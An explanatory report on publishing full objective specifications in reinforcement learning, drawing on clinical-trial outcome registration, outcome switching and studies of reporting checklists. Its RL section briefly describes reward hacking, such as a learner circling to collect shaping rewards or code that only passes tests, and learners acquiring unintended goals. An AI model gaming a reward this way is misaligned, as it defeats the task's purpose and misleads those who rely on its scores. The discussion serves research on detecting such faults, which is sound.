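# Reporting standards for objective specifications in reinforcement learning research

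## What an objective specification contains and how it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning (RL) is machine learning by trial and error, guided by numerical scores called rewards. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and chess, to run the cooling of data centres and, more recently, to turn language models into assistants. The designers of an RL system define what is rewarded instead of programming the behaviour directly, and an optimisation algorithm searches for behaviour that gets a high reward. If the definition is wrong, the behaviour will be wrong too, and a better algorithm makes the problem worse.

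A reporting standard for objective specifications would require researchers and developers to write out the full definition of the objective where others can read it. Many do not do this now. Of the ten driving papers that Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) studied most closely in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, only one described its objective thoroughly. Whether required disclosure would reveal bad objectives sooner depends on what a specification contains and where its mistakes are.

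### From rewards to an objective

RL treats a task as a loop. At each time step the learner, or agent, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that links states to actions or to probabilities of actions, and training adjusts it. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that run. Termination conditions determine when an episode ends. For a car, they might be arrival, a crash or a time limit.

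The reward function is the rule that supplies the number at each step. Training, however, tries to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over the whole episode. In most formulations later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a trajectory τ with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the discounted return is

G(τ) = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

The return is the plain sum of rewards when the discount factor γ is 1, and only the immediate reward when γ is 0. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives two reasons for choosing a value below 1: the sum stays finite when the interaction never ends, and the agent is favoured for reaching rewards sooner. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

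Chance plays a part in most tasks, so the same policy produces different returns on different runs. The performance measure J takes the average:

J(π) = E[G(τ)]

Here π is the policy and E is the expectation over the trajectories that π produces from starting states drawn from a fixed distribution. J ranks all possible policies, and that ranking is the objective. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines an objective specification as information that suffices to rank the policies in a given environment. In the standard formalism, this information is the reward function and the discount factor.

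Their definition takes the environment as given, but readers of a research paper need to be told what it is. The *task specification* is therefore everything that defines the RL problem: the reward function, discount factor, termination conditions, time step, starting states and environment. The *objective specification* is the task specification plus, where people or programs produce the reward indirectly, all the material used to produce it.

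### The same rewards, opposite rankings

Publishing the reward function is not the same as publishing the objective. In a small example that shows why, a car must reach a destination 20 steps away. It receives a reward of −1 for each step, +5 for arriving, and −10 for a crash, which ends the episode. We can compare a car that drives to the destination with one that crashes on its first step.

Without discounting, the careful drive returns −20 + 5 = −15 and the crash returns −1 − 10 = −11. The crash ranks higher because it ends the step penalties. With a discount factor of 0.9, later rewards count for less, so the careful drive returns about −8.1. The crash happens before any discounting applies and still returns −11, so the careful drive now ranks higher. Other parts of the task specification can also reverse the ranking without changing the three reward numbers.

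| Task specification | Return for arriving | Return for crashing on step 1 | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | −15 | −11 | Crash |
| Discount factor 0.9 | −8.1 | −11 | Arrival |
| Discount factor 0.99 | −14.1 | −11 | Crash |
| No discounting, and the car drives on after a crash | −15 | −25 | Arrival |
| No discounting, and each time step lasts twice as long | −5 | −11 | Arrival |

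The switch between the two drives comes at a discount factor just above 0.95. Sharp switches like this are typical. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes a theorem that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, the discount factors from 0 up to 1 divide into finitely many intervals, and the set of best policies stays the same within each. So a reader who knows only that the authors discounted "a little" may not know which behaviour they asked for.

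Starting states matter in the same way. Without discounting, the reward function ranks an immediate crash above any trip longer than 16 steps and below any shorter one. A researcher who tests the car only on ten-step trips will see it drive carefully and may well publish the reward function without noticing the problem.

The length of a time step also changes what a discount factor means. Knox works this out in the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* for driving software that acts every tenth of a second. A reward loses 90% of its value when delayed by about 2.2 seconds at γ = 0.9, or about 23 seconds at γ = 0.99. Even at γ = 0.99, an event a minute away hardly affects the objective.

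A single project often has two discount factors. Knox distinguishes the problem's discount factor, which determines how anyone should score a policy, from the learning algorithm's, which engineers lower to keep training stable. In the deep RL papers Knox has seen, the algorithm's discount factor is usually 0.99 or less. For tasks that end, Knox recommends no discounting in the problem, whatever the algorithm uses. When a paper lists "γ = 0.99" among its training settings, readers can't tell whether the authors meant the future to count for less or only needed the algorithm to converge.

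The policy with the highest discounted return can have the worst undiscounted return. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) constructs a task with two ordinary states and an exit. Moving from the first state to the second gives a reward of −1, moving back gives γ, and exiting from the second state gives −1. Moving back and forth forever loses 1 − γ on each round trip, so the undiscounted return falls without limit. Yet this policy has the highest discounted return, however close γ is to 1. The paper also shows that changing the value assigned to the terminal state can reverse which of two trajectories has the higher discounted return, so that value belongs in the specification too.

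Their example relies on a loop that never ends. For the case where every episode is finite, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that any finite collection of reasoning problems has a critical value below 1, and that discounting with a γ above this value still yields a policy that is best without discounting. Because the critical value depends on the problems, a reader would need to know both the problems and γ to use the result.

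### Rewards that nobody wrote by hand

In the driving example, a person set the reward by typing three numbers. Language models fit the same framework, except that text has no built-in reward. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or piece of a word), and the next state is the longer text. The discount factor acts as a preference for shorter answers, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), though the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets it to 1 for simplicity in most of its derivations. Nothing in a paragraph of text corresponds to winning a game, so developers have to create a score to serve as the reward.

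Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives the reward from people's judgments. People compare outputs and pick the one they prefer. Engineers then train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and use RL to train the original model to score highly with the reward model. The method suits tasks that are hard to put in a formula but easy to judge by eye. Subramani and colleagues cite an early experiment in which it taught a simulated robot to do backflips. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, point out that a person who gives preferences has less control over how the system interprets them than a person who writes the reward. The finished system contains no explicit statement of what it rewards, so the closest record is the comparisons, the instructions to the people who made them, and the reward model's weights.

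Graded rewards come from running a check on each output. The grader may be a program that compares a final answer with a key, a test suite that executes the model's code, or another AI model that scores the output against written criteria. The author writes the check, and a reader can inspect a test suite line by line, but the check is a proxy for what the author wants. A test suite rewards code for passing the tests, whatever else the code does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* cautions that even in mathematics, a rule that verifies answers is not an infallible test of correctness. When the grader is a language model, its instructions and weights both shape the reward, so the instructions alone don't fully specify it.

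*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists termination and the definition of states and actions alongside reward design as parts of setting up the problem. The objective specification for a language model trained with reinforcement learning must include everything a driving task needs, plus the comparison data, rater instructions, reward models, graders and the weights that combine several scores into one.

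### Three kinds of fault

A *misaligned objective* is a training objective that ranks some behaviour above behaviour that its designers, or the people it affects, would prefer. An RL project can also go wrong in two other ways, which show up differently in written reports.

**The written objective is wrong.** Maximising it perfectly would still produce something people reject, as with the undiscounted car. AI safety researchers call the absence of this fault outer alignment. In Knox's wording, the problem given to the optimiser is aligned, whether or not the solution is. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) explains why the fault is so common. A designer writes a reward that works in the scenarios they pictured, but the learner explores a much larger space and reaches situations they never pictured. Repairing the reward is also risky, because rewards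 accumulate over time and compete with one another in ways that are hard to foresee. Because this fault is in the specification itself, a reader with the full text can in principle find it.

**The code differs from the written objective.** A programmer may drop a minus sign, or a library may change the rewards before they reach the learner. Knox warns about clipping, in which an algorithm cuts off large rewards. Suppose the paper gives −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving, and the software clips every reward to between −1 and 1. The penalty for a collision is then no larger than the reward for arriving. Even if the published objective is flawless, readers can't learn from it which objective training used. A mismatch can also hide an error in the written objective. Suppose a paper states the driving task without discounting, and the resulting objective ranks crashing above arriving.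 If the code trains with γ = 0.9, the car will still learn to arrive, and nobody will notice the error until someone reuses the objective with a different algorithm.

**The learner acquires a goal other than the one that training rewarded.** Suppose every training route ends at the eastern edge of the map. "Go to the destination" and "go east" then earn identical rewards throughout training. The reward function is right and the code matches it, but the car may still drive east when the destination lies west. Rani and colleagues call an objective underspecified when behaviour other than the intended one would also be optimal under it, and the training routes here create the same kind of ambiguity. A reader who has the starting states and the map could notice that all the routes run east and see that this mistake is possible. No description of the task can show which goal the network learned,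 because that is a fact about the trained network.

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns high reward while defeating the purpose of the task. In the standard example, a learner moves in circles to collect a reward for progress repeatedly and never reaches the goal. This can happen if the designer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for other steps. Such a reward is a shaping reward, an extra reward that is meant to guide learning but does not itself measure the desired outcome. The learner can keep earning +1 by stepping away and back, whereas reaching the goal would end the rewards. Knox and colleagues prefer to speak of loopholes, because "reward hacking" implies that the learner is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed objective. Their test for a loophole is to alter a trajectory just enough to remove the suspicious behaviour, then compare the returns of the original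 and altered versions. If the worse trajectory has the higher return, the objective very likely has a loophole.

The return helps identify which fault caused bad behaviour. If the return is high, the fault is probably in the objective, either as written or as coded. If it is low, training has probably failed or the learner has some other goal. Knox and colleagues complain that most of the shaped-reward driving papers they examined did not compare policies by their return, so readers could not judge whether frequent collisions came from the reward function or from weak optimisation.

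### Earlier than what, and noticed by whom

If an objective ranks the wrong behaviour higher, would requiring disclosure of the full objective specification lead someone to notice the error before training, publication or deployment, when they would otherwise have noticed it later or never? And would that person be able to change the objective?

If the designer notices an error in the objective before training, they only need to edit it. If they notice it after training but before publication, they must retrain and perhaps discard a set of results. Once the system is in use, people have already been exposed to the resulting behaviour. A disclosure published with a finished paper comes too late for readers to catch an error before training, unless the rules also require prespecification, a dated record of the objective made before the results are known. The designer may still catch flaws while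 writing the disclosure. Knox and colleagues urge authors to write out the full problem partly for this reason. They also conjecture, without having tested it, that papers with missing details tend to have worse reward functions.

Disclosure also has to improve on what designers already do, which is to train a policy, watch it, and adjust the reward when the behaviour looks wrong. Knox and colleagues suspect that this habit explains why they found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature. Designers will have fixed most flaws that show up at once in a simulator before anyone else reads the paper. Readers can still catch flaws that the designer's own tests did not reveal, such as the incentive to crash that exists only on trips longer than 16 steps.

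To catch errors in an objective specification, a reviewer must be able to tell whether a certain behaviour would be optimal for a given task and objective. Rani and colleagues call this the prediction problem. In their user study, people without AI expertise did this about as well with reward functions as with plainly stated goals, which surprised the researchers. The tasks were small and had no element of chance. Prediction is harder when a reward has several weighted terms and an unstated discount factor, and a reviewer cannot do it at all just by reading a reward model.

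## How clinical trials declare their outcomes and how switching is detected

For about twenty years, leading medical journals have asked researchers to register their objectives publicly before a trial begins, so that readers can check whether the published results answer the original question. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance and compare the groups on outcomes such as survival, pain or blood pressure. They choose the most important outcome in advance as the primary outcome, and the rest are secondary. An outcome defines success for a treatment much as a reward function defines it for a learner, though no algorithm is trained on the outcome.

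Researchers who choose their outcomes after seeing the data can make a useless treatment look effective. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If a treatment does nothing and researchers measure 12 independent outcomes, the probability that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Outcomes in real trials are correlated, which lowers the figure. Outcome switching means reporting outcomes that differ from the prespecified ones without saying so. In this example, it would keep readers from knowing that the significant outcome was one of 12.

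### Protocol, registry, report and comparison

Researchers first write a protocol, the full plan of the trial. SPIRIT (Standard Protocol Items: Recommendations for Interventional Trials) is the reporting guideline for protocols. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* lists 34 items, including a version date, a complete definition of each outcome, and a plan for telling the relevant parties about amendments. An ethics committee must approve the protocol before any patient enrols. Researchers often amend protocols during a trial, so every version should include a dated list of changes.

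Researchers then enter the trial's main details in a registry, a public database that dates each entry. ClinicalTrials.gov and the ISRCTN registry both opened in 2000. Registration spread after September 2004, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that it would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first participant (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*). ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the old versions of an entry, so a later edit does not erase the original outcomes. Entries are short and often leave important details unspecified, so readers also need the protocol.

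When the trial is over, the researchers write a report. The guideline for reports is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which dates from 1996 and now has 30 items. Four of them make switching detectable:

- Item 2 asks for the registry, the trial's number and the date of registration. With the date, a reader can check that registration came before enrolment.
- Item 3 asks where readers can find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan.
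- Item 10 asks for important changes made after the trial began, including any outcomes or analyses that the researchers did not prespecify, with reasons.
- Item 14 asks for the prespecified primary and secondary outcomes, each defined in four parts: the measurement variable, the analysis metric, the method of aggregation and the time point.

Finally, someone has to compare the report with the protocol or registry entry. Editors, peer reviewers and readers can do this, but no CONSORT item requires anyone to.

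The comparison is also impossible if the early record is missing, late or vague. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* (Kapp, Esmail et al., 2022) examined 251 reports of drug trials. Only 56% of the trials were registered before recruitment, and 38% had an available protocol. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* covers five psychiatry journals that require advance registration. Of the 181 published trials subject to the rule, 21 still had no registration and 61 were registered late, about half of these by a year or more. Researchers who register that late may already have seen data.

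SPIRIT and CONSORT also leave readers to judge the quality of the trial, because a protocol that fully describes a bad design can still satisfy every SPIRIT item.

### Declared changes are allowed

Researchers may change an outcome during a trial if they report the change. Hopewell and colleagues give the example of a trial whose original primary outcome was death from any cause. Its safety board noticed that fewer patients were dying than expected, too few for a trial of the planned size to reach a clear answer. The steering committee therefore added a second primary outcome, which combined death with hospital admission for heart and circulatory problems. The published report states the old outcome, the new one and the reason for the change.

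According to the report, the board's analysis was also masked, so the data did not show which treatment each group had received. Nobody could therefore have picked the new outcome because it favoured the drug. If the committee had seen results by treatment group, the same change would be much more suspect. For this reason, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, want authors to report when a change was made as well as what it was. Item 10 of this latest revision explicitly covers outcomes and analyses that were not in the original plan.

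### Why an outcome needs four parts

Researchers can measure and summarise blood pressure in many ways, so "blood pressure" alone does not fully define an outcome. A full definition would specify systolic pressure (the variable), its value at a given visit (the metric), the average over each group (the aggregation) and 12 weeks after randomisation (the time point).

An invented trial with four patients in each group shows how much a trial's result can depend on these choices. Systolic pressure in the drug group is 160, 156, 152 and 148 at the start and 146, 144, 142 and 136 after 12 weeks. In the placebo group, it is 150, 150, 146 and 146 at the start and 138, 138, 146 and 146 after 12 weeks. Mean systolic pressure at four weeks is 138 on the drug and 145 on placebo, and mean diastolic pressure at 12 weeks is 85 on the drug and 88 on placebo.

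| Outcome | Drug | Placebo | Better group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean systolic pressure at 12 weeks | 142 | 142 | Neither |
| Different variable: mean diastolic pressure at 12 weeks | 85 | 88 | Drug |
| Different metric: mean change in systolic pressure from the start to 12 weeks | −12 | −6 | Drug |
| Different aggregation: patients with systolic pressure below 140 at 12 weeks | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | Placebo |
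| Different time point: mean systolic pressure at 4 weeks | 138 | 145 | Drug |

All five rows describe the same patients, and a registry entry that lists only "blood pressure" fits all of them. A reader who compared that entry with the report would find no discrepancy. The driving reward had a similar problem, because its ranking flipped depending on an unstated discount factor.

Groups this small exaggerate the effect, but *Outcome pre-specification requires sufficient detail to guard against outcome switching* (Kahan and Jairath, 2018) found a large one in a real trial of 936 patients with bleeding in the upper gut. The trial compared liberal and restrictive blood transfusion policies, and its main clinical outcome was further bleeding. Kahan and Jairath created eight definitions of "further bleeding" by varying three things: whether bleeding that had never stopped counted or only bleeding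 that restarted, whether a doctor had to see the bleeding directly or could infer it from symptoms, and whether the count ended at discharge or on day 28.

Kahan and Jairath expressed each result as an odds ratio, which is the odds of further bleeding under the restrictive policy divided by the odds under the liberal one. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The eight ratios ranged from 0.23, which was very strong evidence for the restrictive policy, to 0.94, which was almost no evidence of a difference. Five were statistically significant. These results come from a single trial, and Kahan and Jairath do not suggest that its researchers chose a definition to suit the results. To remove ambiguity, they propose that a protocol include the computer code that will calculate the outcome from the trial's database.

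### COMPare: checking every trial in five journals

The most thorough test of whether anyone enforces these rules is *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), by a team based at the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford. The team checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. The CONSORT group listed all five journals as endorsing its guideline.

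For each trial, a researcher looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, or a later one with a log of changes. If neither was available, the researcher used the last registry entry made before the trial began. The researcher then listed the prespecified outcomes, searched the report and its appendices for each one, and noted any new outcomes that the authors had not flagged as new. A second researcher checked the work and a senior academic repeated it. The team counted a declared change as correct reporting, whatever the reason for it. Each trial took between one and seven hours.

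Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. Across all the trials, 76% of the 97 primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes were correctly reported. The trial reports also included 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial. Only 13.7% of all new outcomes carried the required statement that they were new.

| Journal | Trials | With a public pre-trial protocol | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Correction letters published |
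|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0 | 44% | 31% | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 0 | 25% | 72% | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 7 | 82% | 70% | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 3 | 71% | 65% | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 19 | 96% | 47% | 0 of 20 |
| All | 67 | 29 | 76% | 55% | 23 of 58 |

The rows for individual journals are based on small numbers. The *BMJ* figure of 25%, for example, is one primary outcome out of four. The 87% is also easy to misread, because a trial counted toward it if even one secondary outcome was missing. Thirteen trials (19%) did not report a prespecified primary outcome at all.

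The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The Lancet* gave readers two weeks to submit a letter, then took 150 days on average to publish the team's letters. The journals made only two formal corrections. The *BMJ* corrected one trial report, and *Annals* corrected one article's statement that the protocol was available on request, after the drug company Gilead had told the team that it was confidential.

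### What the editors and trialists objected

The *New England Journal*'s editors replied that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". They added that they lacked space for every outcome and that any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol and registry. Goldacre and colleagues answered that authors had found room for 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial, and that few readers would spend up to seven hours on a check. *JAMA*'s editors considered inaccurate registry entries mainly a matter for those who oversee registries. Goldacre and colleagues held that a report should be corrected if it departs from the registered outcomes.

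The editors of *Annals* argued that plans can turn out to be wrong and that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". But CONSORT permits changes as long as authors declare them. The editors also accused the team of treating the registry as the gold standard when protocols are better. The team did prefer protocols, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol that predated the trial. In April 2016 *Annals* began to require that protocols be published alongside trials, a change it said it had already planned.

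Part of the dispute was factual. The *New England Journal* gave journalists a list of nine supposed errors in the team's work on two trials, and Goldacre and colleagues rejected all nine. In one case, the editors had mistaken a measurement from the fourth week of treatment for one due four weeks after treatment ended. Goldacre and colleagues were judging their own work, but they had posted their coding of every outcome online for others to check. They acknowledged two errors among 756 discrepancies.

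Twenty teams of trialists also replied in print or online. A companion paper by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), also titled *COMPare*, analyses their letters. Eight teams acknowledged a specific discrepancy. Others cited the difficulty of running trials or denied having a motive to manipulate anything, although the Oxford team's letters had made no claim about motives.

Two of the trialists' objections are more substantial. The researchers behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for resistant high blood pressure, wrote that they had registered every reported outcome before anyone could see results by treatment group. If so, the results cannot have guided their choice of outcomes. But CONSORT still required them to declare changes made after the trial began, and readers could not easily reconstruct those changes, because ClinicalTrials.gov listed one set of outcomes in February 2015 and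 another in July, and neither matched the June protocol.

Investigators on one *BMJ* trial objected that COMPare counted each time point as a separate outcome, which gave their trial 21 undeclared outcomes from repeated measurements of depression and anxiety. Goldacre and colleagues defend the rule because researchers who measure repeatedly can choose the time point with the most favorable result, as the blood-pressure example shows. But these investigators had reported all their time points, so readers could also see the less favorable results. COMPare's totals are good evidence that authors and editors ignored the rule, but weaker evidence of how many trials misled anyone.

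### How common switching is, and whom it favours

Other researchers have mostly counted only primary outcomes. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (2015), a systematic review of 27 studies, found that in the median study 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a larger review, combines 70 articles on primary outcomes and estimates that between 29% and 37% of trials have such a discrepancy. For secondary outcomes, the estimate is between 50% and 75%. Results vary so much between articles that a new one could plausibly find anything from 10% to 68% for primary outcomes.

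The measured rate of outcome switching depends partly on which version of the registry entry is compared with the published report. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (2026) uses the last version and finds different primary outcomes in 8 of 45 trials. This method misses any change that trial investigators had already made in the registry. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, a 2026 review of exercise after knee replacement, applies a stricter test. Only 4 of its 13 prospectively registered trials had a single primary outcome that stayed the same from registration to report.

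Discrepancies matter more because authors seldom declare them. The 2023 review estimates that between 4% and 19% of studies with an outcome discrepancy disclosed it, although most of the articles it covers did not record disclosure. Kapp and colleagues found inconsistent primary outcomes in 104 COVID-19 trials, 16 of which disclosed the inconsistency. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* (Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud, 2022) found that 23 of 101 trials had switched a primary outcome and that no report mentioned the switch.

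Whether switching favours significant results is less certain. Only eight of the 27 studies in the 2015 review examined this, and they found that switching favoured significance in half the trials. In the 2023 review, between 49% and 66% of discrepancies favoured significance. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often a change made without regard to the results would count as favourable. The 2023 review also found no clear evidence that studies with discrepancies were more likely to contain significant results than studies without them. Among the 16 colorectal trials that Pellat and colleagues could assess, the switch favoured significance in six.

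Other studies give stronger evidence of bias. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026), a non-systematic review, cites a 2009 study in which 19 of 23 assessable discrepancies favoured significant results. It also cites a 2019 analysis of 389 trials, in which those with a changed primary outcome reported larger treatment effects. By contrast, it describes a review of 600 stroke trials that rated only 5% of the assessable ones at high risk of biased reporting of the primary outcome, though the reviewers could find a protocol or registry entry for just 123 of the 600.

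To tell whether a switch made the treatment look better, a reader needs the result for the outcome that the authors dropped. That result is often unpublished, so counting switches more carefully will not settle the question.

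## Whether reporting requirements change what researchers report

All five journals in the COMPare study had endorsed CONSORT, yet most of the trials they published contained undeclared discrepancies. The guideline may still have helped, since reports in those journals could have been worse without it. To find out, researchers have compared journals with and without a given rule, and some have randomly assigned manuscripts to different editorial procedures. In these studies, asking for fuller reports had little effect. Assigning someone to check each report had a larger effect, though the evidence for this comes from fewer and smaller studies.

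### Endorsement by journals

A journal counts as endorsing CONSORT if it recommends the guideline in an editorial, mentions it in its instructions to authors, or asks for a completed checklist. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a systematic review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. The review uses 27 measures of completeness: the 22 checklist items of the time, four details of blinding (who was kept unaware of each patient's treatment) and a total score. Reports in endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of the 27, but only five of the differences were significant at the review's strict 1% threshold. The largest of the five was in allocation concealment, the steps that stop recruiters from knowing which group the next patient will join. Reports in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely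 to describe it adequately.

None of the 50 evaluations was randomised, so the review cannot show that endorsement caused the difference. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors, and reporting has improved over time. Turner and colleagues also could not find out what most journals did with the guideline after endorsing it. Hopewell and colleagues cite the review in the 2025 CONSORT statement and accept that it does not prove a causal effect.

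Two studies of other guidelines suggest that journal endorsement matters less than the general trend towards fuller reporting. In *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd*, Leung, Rousseau-Blass and colleagues (2018) examined 236 papers from journals that did or did not support ARRIVE, a 2010 guideline for reporting animal experiments. Between 2009 and 2015, the average share of items that papers fully reported rose from 55.3% to 60.5% in supporting journals and from 51.8% to 60.2% in the others. *Assessing reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts in psychiatry* reports a similar result for the CONSORT guideline on abstracts. Average scores rose from 38.4% across all journals before the guideline's publication to 45.9% in endorsing journals and 45.4% in the others afterwards.

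### Asking authors for a checklist

A journal can go further and require authors to fill in the guideline's checklist. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested this at *PLOS ONE* in the IICARus trial, reported in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*. They randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal research either to normal handling or to a request for an ARRIVE checklist giving the page on which each item appeared. The email told authors that their manuscript could not advance without the checklist. If the checklist did not arrive, the editors asked a second time and then let the manuscript through anyway. No one compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

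The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, and trained assessors scored them without knowing which group each belonged to. No manuscript met every requirement. The median manuscript met 39.5% of the relevant requirements with the checklist and 36.8% without it. Compliance improved significantly on only one of the 38 requirements, describing the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, where it was 74.1% with the checklist and 52.1% without it. For the requirement closest to an objective specification, defining the primary and secondary outcomes, compliance was 3.0% with the checklist and 1.8% without it. Almost all authors had returned the form, and the pattern was the same among the 301 accepted manuscripts that came with a completed one.

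The form may have been too long or too general. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, tested a tailored version. Authors revising a trial report for one of 46 journals described their trial on a website, and half of them received a checklist made for that type of trial. The analysis covered 197 reports. Reports in the checklist group contained an average of 51% of the most important items, compared with 47% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About a fifth of the authors misdescribed their trial, so the website gave them the wrong checklist, or would have if they had been in the checklist group.

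The results at the *Nature* journals look much better. From May 2013, these journals required authors in the life sciences to submit a checklist. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares papers from before and after the change with papers on similar topics in other journals. Its main measure is whether a paper on animal experiments covers four practices: randomisation, blinding, sample size calculation, and the exclusion of animals from analysis. A paper could comply by stating that the researchers had not randomised or had not used blinding.

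| Animal studies that reported | *Nature* journals, before | *Nature* journals, after | Other journals, before | Other journals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four practices | 0% | 16% | 1% | 1% |
| A method of randomisation | 2% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| No method, but a statement about randomisation | 8% | 64% | 5% | 10% |
| Use of blinding | 4% | 23% | 1% | 4% |
| No use of blinding, but a statement about it | 2% | 55% | 1% | 1% |
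| A sample-size calculation | 2% | 15% | 0% | 2% |
| No calculation, but a statement about it | 2% | 58% | 1% | 1% |

*The "no ... but" rows give percentages of the papers that remain after removing those in the row above.*

Much of the gain came from papers that mentioned a practice without reporting that the researchers had used it. This still helps readers, because when a paper states that nobody was blinded, they can see a weakness that it would previously have left out.

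The matched papers make a general trend an unlikely explanation, but the study is observational, and the *Nature* journals may have changed in other ways in 2013. Their rule was also harder to ignore than the one at *PLOS ONE*. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, which compares *Nature* with *Cell*, reports that *Nature* sends a manuscript to reviewers only after receiving the checklist and asks for an updated one with every revision. This stricter enforcement could explain part of the difference from IICARus, in which about 1% of manuscripts in each group covered all four practices, but that is a guess because nobody has randomised manuscripts to the *Nature* rule.

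### Asking reviewers to look

If authors fill in forms without changing their papers, journals might ask peer reviewers to catch the omissions. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised trials of this idea. In each trial, one group of reviewers received an email that listed ten important, often neglected reporting items and asked them to check the manuscript for each one and request any that were missing.

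The first trial, CONSORT-PR, covered 243 published trial reports from seven journals. The reports contained 69.3% of the ten items when reviewers had received the email and 66.6% when they had not. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to 8.0 percentage points, so a large benefit is unlikely. SPIRIT-PR applied the same method to 178 published trial protocols in *BMJ Open*, where the figures were 46.1% with the email and 45.6% without it.

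A general reminder may leave reviewers with too much work, especially if they have to look up the registry entry themselves. PRE-REPORT, a trial by Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022), removed that step. Thirteen medical journals began with their usual practice and switched, in random order, to sending reviewers a data sheet. The sheet showed whether the trial under review was registered, when registration and enrolment had begun, and which primary outcomes were registered at that time. Published primary outcomes matched clear, prospectively registered ones in 27 of 68 trials (40%) after the switch and 40 of 105 (38%) before it. After adjustment, the estimated effect was slightly negative, with a 90% interval from −27 to 15 percentage points. The trial therefore found no evidence of a benefit, though it can't rule out a moderate one. The journals' editors could also see the data sheets, according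 to the conference abstract, *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*.

Some reviewers make the record less accurate. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* (Hopewell, Witt and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of researchers from 893 trials published in leading journals, of whom 258 replied. Eight said that an editor or reviewer had asked them to change or clarify the primary outcome, and one of these had been told to present a single primary outcome although the protocol specified two. Another request, for extra analyses, was reported by 94 of the 258, and in 72 of those cases the published article did not indicate that the extra analyses were unplanned. These proportions are rough because only 29% of those surveyed replied, but a reviewer who asks for a new analysis without consulting the protocol can easily create the kind of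 discrepancy that COMPare counted.

### Giving someone the job of checking

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, separated the reporting check from the rest of the review. They recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial report, trained them online, and assigned each one manuscript. A tool called COBPeer broke eight areas of CONSORT into yes-or-no questions about specific information. For a ninth area, the novices compared the manuscript's primary outcome with the one in the registry. Pairs of experienced systematic reviewers supplied the reference answers.

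The novices classified 6.39 of the nine areas correctly on average, against 5.03 for the journals' own reviewers. They caught 61% of switched primary outcomes, while the journals' reviewers had raised 11%. But they also wrongly reported a switch in 23% of the manuscripts without one, against 2% for the journals' reviewers. If 30 of 100 manuscripts contained a switch, the novices would catch about 18 of them and raise about 16 false alarms, while the journals' reviewers would catch about three and raise about one false alarm. An editor would have to recheck the roughly 34 manuscripts the novices flagged, but that is much less work than fully checking all 100.

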